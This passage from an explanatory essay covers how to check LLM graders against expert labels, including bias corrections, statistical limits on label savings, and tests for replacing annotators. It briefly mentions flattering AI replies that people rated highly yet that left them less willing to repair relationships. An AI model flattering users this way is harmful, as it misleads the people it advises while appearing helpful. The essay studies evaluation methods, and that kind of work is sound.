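3. Measure how well the experts agree with one another.
4. Measure how well the grader agrees with each expert, counting misses and false alarms separately.
5. Repeat the check when the grader, its prompt, the chatbot or the task changes.

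If the developer uses some of the labels to improve the grader's prompt, the final test needs fresh labels, which the German rheumatology study lacked.

The number of outputs experts need to check depends on the question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a grader or lay raters agree with experts more often, and the grader matches the experts on 85% of outputs while the lay raters match them on 75%. If only the grader matches them on 18% of outputs and only the lay raters do on 8%, the study needs about 200 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 800 to detect a five-point difference. The dietetics and mental health study had 25 prompts in each field.

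Testing a new grader takes fairly little expert work, because it can grade outputs that experts have already labelled. A new chatbot requires more, because it writes new outputs and makes different mistakes. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, reports that adding new models becomes harder over time, because the original experts eventually become unavailable and a second group would produce somewhat different numbers.

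### Why repeatability isn't validity

Many developers skip expert checking. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. Combining verdicts can make scores steadier without bringing them closer to an expert's.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the two properties separately. Two small open-weight models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

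| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent of the two graders but the less accurate. On maths questions, its scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.026), and overall it scored answers 23 points too high on average. The two models' scores also correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human scores.

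Tiwari doesn't describe the nine raters as experts, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Stronger graders would probably do better. But any grader can give repeatable scores without agreeing with experts. For example, one that gives every answer a 70 is perfectly repeatable but useless. Repeatability is still worth checking, because a grader whose scores vary widely between runs can't reliably match experts closely in a single run.

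### What can a developer learn without experts?

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried to do as much as possible before involving experts. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Five graders, three run locally and two commercial, then scored the coaching on seven qualities. Claude Sonnet 5 had written all the training scenarios and reference answers, and no human expert had checked them.

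The screening found practical problems, such as some of the Qwen coach's outputs breaking off early and one commercial grader reporting invented facts that no other grader flagged. On six of the seven qualities, DeShong and colleagues could not distinguish two of the local graders' agreement with the commercial graders from the commercial graders' agreement with each other. No grader met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family. Results like these help a developer decide which graders experts should spend time checking.

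The study by DeShong and colleagues couldn't establish whether any of the coaching was clinically correct. One grader reported invented facts, and it may have been wrong or may have been the only grader to catch them. The study also couldn't clearly show which of the two coaches was better. Granite led Qwen in 29 of 35 comparisons, but partly because of Qwen's incomplete outputs. DeShong and colleagues propose a final stage in which experts grade the answers independently, but they have not carried it out.

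Their rule for keeping a grader is also easier to pass with less data. They keep a grader if they detect no difference between it and the commercial graders, and a small study detects few differences. They acknowledge that failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that the graders are equivalent.

Statistical methods can sometimes replace expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that compares several imperfect measurements of the same items and infers how often each one is wrong. It works only if the measurements' errors are independent after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. Model graders often make the same errors, so a group of them may well fail this condition. The paper recommends methods based on expert labels when independence is doubtful and a researcher can collect those labels.

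### Correcting a pass rate

With expert labels, a developer can correct the grader's overall score. This requires two numbers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of faulty answers that it fails. The grader passes some good answers and some faulty ones, so

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

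Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of the answers from each of two chatbots, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. Its specificity for chatbot A is 0.70, so A's true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. It passes a larger share of B's bad answers, perhaps because it has the same gaps in knowledge as B, so its specificity for B is only 0.50. B's true pass rate is then 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%, which is ten points lower than A's despite the equal raw scores.

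The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If experts label 100 of A's answers, only about 23 will be faulty, too few to estimate specificity well. The corrected pass rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If the developer ignored the grader and used the experts' pass rate on the 100 answers, the margin would be about 8 points. The formula is therefore most useful when the developer already has good estimates from a larger set of labels and has reason to think they still apply.

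### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a small set of labels. The grader scores all the answers, and experts label a random sample of them. The estimate is

grader's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (experts' pass rate − grader's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On a further 100, the experts pass 78 and the grader passes 82. The estimated expert pass rate is then 80 + (78 − 82), or 76%. This is lower than the experts' 78% on the sample because the sample seems to have been slightly easy, since the grader passed 82% of it but only 80% of the rest.

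For chatbot A, the margin of error with 100 labels falls from about 8 points to about 6. A refinement of the method gives the grader less weight when its scores predict the experts' scores poorly, so a bad grader does little harm. The method works even if the grader favours its own model family, because it doesn't depend on why the grader errs. It assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

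*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and another method on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did alone. The other method did better overall but was less consistent. The comparison assumed that the expert labels were correct, which is doubtful in fields where experts often disagree.

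Neither this method nor the formula corrects individual verdicts, so a hospital could learn that about 76% of its chatbot's replies are good without learning which ones are bad.

### Why the saving is limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. With 200 labels, for example, the estimate is no more precise than one from 400 labels and no grader, even if the grader scores a million answers.

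The theorem applies under these assumptions:

- Experts and the grader each give a yes-or-no score.
- The experts label a random sample.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, and uses only the scores rather than the content of the answers.
- The grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good. This is how Dorner and colleagues express the idea that the grader is no more accurate than the model, for tasks where grading and answering are about equally hard.

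The proof has two parts. In the first, they show that an expert label can become worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. The grader's scores can predict a share ρ² of the variation in the experts' verdicts, and the expert labels have to cover the rest. Prediction-powered inference reaches this limit if the grader scores enough answers.

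In the second part, they show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is no more accurate than the chatbot. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are faulty. The grader then makes at least 100 mistakes. In the best case, it flags all 100 faulty answers but also 100 good ones, so every unflagged answer is good and half of the flagged ones are faulty. Without the grader, the variance of the experts' verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With it, only the flagged fifth of the answers remains uncertain, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each expert label used with the grader is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. If a share f of the answers is faulty, the same calculation gives 2(1 − f), which approaches 2 as faults become rarer but never reaches it.

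High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, since even a grader that passes every answer can reach it when faults are rare.

Dorner and colleagues also used real data to calculate how far a model grader could reduce the number of labels needed. With GPT-4 as the grader on MT-Bench, the best possible reduction was nearly half in some cases but never more. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was often much less than half, and it exceeded half only when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

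### What escapes the theorem?

The main exception is a grader that is more accurate than the chatbot. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when a large model grades a small one, when checking is much easier than answering, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised grader.

A grader can also need less expert checking when experts have told it what to look for. The Mayo Clinic grader followed the physicians' decision tree and agreed with them on whether a response was correct 93% of the time. Calling every response correct would have matched them only 72% of the time. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.84, so each physician's label would be worth more than three labels used without the grader.

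Other ways to avoid the theorem's limit seem to help less. Having the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no made labels somewhat more valuable in the tests, but a similar limit applies. A developer can also divide the questions by subject and sample each subject separately. When Dorner and colleagues had Claude grade the slightly weaker GPT-4, a label used with Claude's grades was worth more than two labels alone in only 6 of 57 subjects.

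The theorem also concerns the accuracy of a score, but a developer may need only a ranking. A grader that is often wrong can still rank models correctly if its mistakes are random and affect every model equally. In a simulation, a grader that was right only 60% of the time preserved the ranking almost perfectly, though real graders' mistakes are rarely that random.

### When may a model replace a human annotator?

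The methods so far use experts to correct the grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a test for whether a model can take over the labelling. It recommends at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three physicians and a grader label the same 100 replies. The test leaves out one physician and asks, for each reply, whether she or the grader agrees better with the other two. A tie counts for both. The grader wins against her if

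ρ_g > ρ_h − ε

by a statistically significant margin. Here ρ_g is the share of replies on which the grader does at least as well as the physician, and ρ_h is the share on which she does at least as well as the grader. The test then leaves out each of the other physicians in turn. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests. With three physicians, it needs two wins.

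The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the people it replaces, and it lets a grader pass even if it is somewhat worse than they are. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is therefore largest for experts, who often work in the fields where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues say researchers may choose a stricter value for that reason.

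The basic test can also pass a useless grader when one verdict is rare. Suppose the physicians always agree, and 10 of the 100 replies are unsafe. A grader that calls every reply safe ties with each physician on 90 replies and loses on 10, so ρ_g is 0.90 and ρ_h is 1. With ε at 0.2, the grader passes comfortably. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare verdicts more weight. In that version, ρ_g drops to 0.50 and the grader fails, which makes it the better choice for testing safety graders.

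On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that model graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other. But most MT-Bench items had labels from only two people, so the test had little data to use. Results also varied within datasets. In the dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the ten questions none did. A developer therefore has to test each criterion separately.

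If only one expert is available, another version compares the grader with non-experts to see which matches the expert better. This is very close to the choice between model grading and lay ratings. But a grader can win easily if the non-experts are careless, so researchers need to report who the non-experts were.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a newer test for cases where the same people did not label all the items. It checks whether agreement in a panel of people and a model is not meaningfully worse than in an all-human panel. Both tests require evidence that the model is good enough, so a model usually fails when there are too few labels, whereas under the dental study's rule it passes. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human annotators.

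### Can developers correct user ratings in the same way?

In principle, the formula and prediction-powered inference can correct user ratings too, because both work for any cheap score. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowd workers. In practice, user ratings often contain too little information about faults for the correction to help much.

Suppose experts would fail 20% of a chatbot's answers, and users like 95% of the good answers and 85% of the faulty ones. Users then like 93% overall, about the same share as in the rheumatology study. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.95 + 0.15 − 1 = 0.10, so it multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. If a friendlier tone raised the share of likes by one point, the corrected pass rate would rise by ten points. Prediction-powered inference avoids this instability,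 but the user ratings would add almost no precision. Even with millions of ratings, 200 expert labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 205 expert labels alone. With the grader and chatbot A from the earlier example, the same 200 labels would be about as precise as 375.

These user figures are invented, and more critical users would make the ratings more useful. But users choose which answers to rate, and they may be more likely to leave without rating a poor one. If experts label only rated answers, the correction won't cover the rest. A developer can solve this by drawing the expert sample from all conversations and treating "no rating" as a third kind of score.

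The alternative annotator test is harder to adapt because it requires several people to judge the same items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used it with 288 annotators who each rated only 10 pairs, so the tests for each annotator had too little data to be informative. The problem would be worse with ordinary users, since each usually rates only their own conversations.

User ratings may be more useful for deciding what experts should read. Experts could read every disliked answer and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their shares of all answers. This would show them more of the answers users object to without distorting the overall estimate. The random sample would still have to be large enough to find faults in answers that users liked or never rated.

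## Is agreement with experts the right standard?

Prediction-powered inference and similar corrections move scores from model graders or users towards those experts would have given, which helps only if experts are the right people to ask. A physician can judge better than a parent whether a reply about a feverish baby is safe, but the parent knows better whether it was reassuring.

### How a reply felt

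In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the crowd workers agreed with the support seekers (the people who had shared their problems) better than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. All six questions behind these figures were about how a reply made the seeker feel, so the experts were guessing at something the seekers knew.

As Kumar and colleagues suspect, the crowd's advantage may only reflect generous rating by both groups. The seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because harsh scores seemed ungrateful. Another way of writing weighted kappa shows how much this could matter:

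κ_w = 2 r s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the two raters' scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the gap between their averages. Suppose the crowd workers and the experts both have a correlation of 0.5 with the seekers, and everyone's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the crowd's average is 1 point below the seekers', its kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is 2.7 points below, their kappa is 0.11. The whole difference in kappa could therefore arise because the crowd and the seekers both scored generously, but only if the experts scored much lower than the seekers. A rank correlation would show whether the crowd was better at telling which replies had worked, but Kumar and colleagues give only the kappas.

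The result is also less solid than it would be if the six questions were independent. All six concern the same 50 conversations, and the experts' answers to most of the Perceived Empathy questions overlapped so heavily that those questions count as little more than one.

A grader's agreement with experts on these questions is almost no evidence of whether it can judge how a reply felt to the seeker. Gemini's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.63 on the six questions, but Kumar and colleagues don't report its agreement with the seekers. If these were ordinary correlations, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts and 0.11 between the experts and the seekers would be consistent with anything from −0.73 to 0.86 between Gemini and the seekers. Gemini's agreement with the crowd, whose scores were closer to the seekers', was only 0.06 to 0.13.

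A model may still be good at reading emotions. *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people at inferring what others feel, and that the meaning of the words alone can be enough. But recognising the emotion in someone's story is easier than predicting how a particular reply will affect them, because the effect depends on more than the text. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who collected the Perceived Empathy conversations, found that AI replies can make people feel heard, but less so when the replies are labelled as AI-written. A grader given only the text would give the same score with or without the label.

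The best defence of the expert standard is that people can feel good about poor support. People who got flattering replies about their personal conflicts rated the replies highly and became less willing to repair the relationship. Support seekers know best whether they felt understood, but they may not be the best judges of whether the supporter gave them sound advice or encouraged them to think the problem through.

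### What teachers approve and what students use

Experts and users can also disagree because they are rating different things. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) studied a compulsory university English course. Three automated systems commented on grammatical errors in 20,255 essay drafts by 1,899 students, who could like or dislike each comment. Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, rated a sample of 581 comments.

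The teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to comments that students had liked and 3.83 to ones they had disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). Coyne and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of rating "capture fundamentally different constructs".

The evidence for this is weak. Students gave fewer than 600 ratings, 92% of them likes, so the teachers can have seen at most 45 disliked comments. With so few, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. When students explained a dislike, they always complained that the comment was wrong or highlighted the wrong text, and the teachers were checking for both. Students and teachers also agreed on the worst system, which filled in fixed templates instead of having a language model write the comments. On the comments that students had viewed or rated, the teachers gave it an average of 3.46, against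 4.45 and 4.57 for the other two systems. Students liked 90.0% of its comments, against 95.2% and 93.1% for the others, although that gap is of borderline significance.

Half of the students never opened the feedback. Teachers who read a comment can judge whether it is correct, but not whether students will open it.

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, measured what students did with feedback. They analysed 10,235 submissions to an introductory programming course at Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on every program that failed a test. GPT-4.1 compared each program with the student's next attempt and decided, sentence by sentence, whether the student had acted on the feedback and whether they had applied it correctly. This gives two scores:

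uptake = sentences acted on / all sentences

success = sentences applied correctly / sentences acted on

If a comment has four sentences and the student acts on two of them, one correctly, both scores are 50%.

GPT-4.1 also graded the feedback against eight teaching criteria, such as whether it located the mistake. Feedback that met a criterion generally had higher uptake, but students were hardly more likely to apply it correctly. The clearest exception was the rule against revealing the answer. Success was higher when the tutor revealed it, at 68% against 51% in one semester and 79% against 53% in another semester with a different version of the tutor. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied the answer.

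Some of the link between good teaching and uptake may exist only because the same model judged both. The model may have been more likely to attribute an edit to a clear sentence, even when the student would have made the edit anyway. Two people checked its judgments, but on only 20 interactions.

Students also rated how helpful the feedback was. Niousha and colleagues report that these ratings were more strongly associated with uptake and success than with the teaching criteria. Uptake and success did predict the ratings more consistently, but neither set of measures predicted them well. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall rate, the teaching criteria reached 0.0048 and uptake and success together reached 0.0047. One option on the rating scale was "helpful, all fixed", so a student whose program now worked had an obvious reason to choose a high rating.

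These studies don't show that teachers apply the wrong standard. Expert approval is evidence that advice deserves to be followed, but a developer needs separate evidence that people follow it, since even a correct comment can go unread. People can also find a comment easy to use and learn nothing from it.

### What people learn

A student who copies a tutor's answer does well on the next submission but may fail the exam, so how good the tutor looks depends on which of the two is checked. Universities have faced this problem for decades, because they use students' ratings of professors to decide on promotions.

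Researchers usually study student ratings of instructors in courses with many sections, where different instructors teach the same material. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam marks. Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 in a 1981 meta-analysis, and universities often cited it as proof that students can judge teaching.

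*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 such studies and found a correlation of 0.23. Many had fewer than ten sections. With eight sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so small published studies tend to overstate the correlation. Correcting for this reduced it to 0.12. A section full of strong students can also make its instructor look effective. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

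Those studies mostly measured learning at the end of the course. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) followed students for longer at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Every section of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and professors marked the exams jointly, so a lenient professor couldn't raise their own students' marks. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus.

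Professors with better student evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (rank correlation 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations. Carrell and West suspect that some professors taught to the exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped only in later courses.

The negative result is less certain than the positive one. The results were in the same direction for all six evaluation questions, but only three of the negative relationships were significant at the 5% level, compared with all six positive ones. The effects were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by about 5% of a standard deviation in both calculus and later courses, and no rating could track differences that small very well.

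Still, a researcher who had looked only at the calculus exam would have concluded that student evaluations work. Students give an AI tutor a thumbs-up long before any exam. After the meta-analysis by Uttl and colleagues, the medical-education podcast *#KeyLIMEpodcast 125* suggested keeping student ratings but renaming them from "teacher evaluation" to "learner satisfaction". "Satisfaction" would also be an accurate label for most user ratings of chatbots.

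The two studies don't show that experts would have predicted learning better, because neither compared students' ratings with experts' ratings. Carrell and West cite Jacob and Lefgren (2004), who found that school principals' evaluations of teachers were the best predictor of pupils' achievement. That is some evidence in favor of expert judgment, but principals watch teachers for months, while an expert who rates a chatbot usually sees a single reply.

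The study by Niousha and colleagues comes close to linking ratings of AI advice with results, but it follows students only to their next submission. The researchers recommend randomly assigning students to tutors within one semester and then testing what the students have learned. If teachers, students and a model grader also rated the feedback, the experiment would show whose ratings best predict what students can later do without the tutor.

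Outcomes can't replace expert judgment everywhere, because serious harm is often rare. Suppose one version of a medical chatbot leads to serious harm for 1 in 1,000 users and another for 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and some of those users would be harmed. A physician can reject the worse reply without such a trial, because medicine has already learned from earlier patients what happens to young infants with untreated infections. Using expert judgment as a substitute for outcomes works best in fields that have tested their advice, and deserves less trust where experts rarely find out what happened to the people they advised.

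### When experts disagree

Using experts as the standard also requires them to agree with each other, and often they don't. The English teachers' agreement on the overall quality of a comment was only 0.45 (Krippendorff's alpha). When Coyne and colleagues reviewed some of the disagreements with them, the teachers stood by their ratings and gave reasons, which suggests they differed about teaching rather than rated carelessly. Kumar and colleagues likewise argue against treating their experts' ratings as the single truth.

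Researchers usually take the majority verdict, which discards how much the experts disagreed. If all five physicians accept one reply and only three of the five accept another, both replies get the same label. Reporting the share of experts who accept each reply would show the difference.

It would also change which grader looks better. Suppose a share s of experts accept a reply, and a grader estimates the probability of acceptance as p. If we compare that estimate with the verdict of a randomly chosen expert, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the average squared error is

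(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term is the grader's own error, and the second comes from the experts' disagreement, which no grader can remove. For a reply that 60% of experts accept, a grader that estimates 0.6 has an error of 0.24, and one that estimates 0.9 has an error of 0.33. If the researchers had labelled the reply "acceptable" because most experts accepted it, the overconfident grader would have looked better, with an error of 0.01 against the other's 0.16.

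Measuring the share of experts who would accept a given reply takes more experts than most studies have. If three out of five accept it, the share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Five verdicts per reply are still useful for comparing graders over hundreds of replies, because the errors in the individual shares largely average out.

Some disagreements among experts should be resolved, not reported as a percentage. If one physician in five rejects a reply because two drugs interact, the others may not have known about the interaction, and someone should look it up. Reporting the split makes sense when experts still disagree after hearing one another's reasons.

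### Whose rating is evidence for what?

The right person to ask depends on the claim, and one reply can raise several kinds.

| Type of claim | In the fever case | Whose rating is evidence | What a model grader can stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness and safety | Does the reply say when a baby needs emergency care? | Physicians | Repeated checks against criteria or answers that physicians have approved |
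| Felt experience | Did the reply reassure the parent? | The parent | A forecast of how parents usually react, if it has matched their own reports before |
| Taste | Is the reply pleasant to read? | The people it is meant for | A vote by those readers, if it has matched their choices before |
| Effect | Did the parent get the baby to hospital in time? | Nobody's, since this takes a record of what happened | The work of sorting through such records |

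When graders judge taste, the developer has to decide whose preferences matter. Trained writers and general readers disagreed about whether human prose was better than prose from prompted models, and neither group was mistaken. A literary magazine has reason to follow the writers, while a company that sells bedtime stories has reason to follow parents and children. A grader that agrees with one group may predict the other's preferences poorly.

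Even experts can only predict whether feedback will help students. A model grader is most useful here when it records what students changed after getting feedback, rather than predicting what will help them. GPT-4.1 did this for thousands of revisions in the programming course. In a small check of that work, its kappa with two people was 0.67 and 0.76 on whether students had used the feedback, and at least 0.80 on whether they had applied it correctly.

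A single overall score mixes all four claims, so a reply that omits a needed warning can still score well because it is warm and well written. A developer can avoid this by first having a grader apply the physicians' safety criteria, with physicians checking a sample, and then letting parents choose among the replies that pass.
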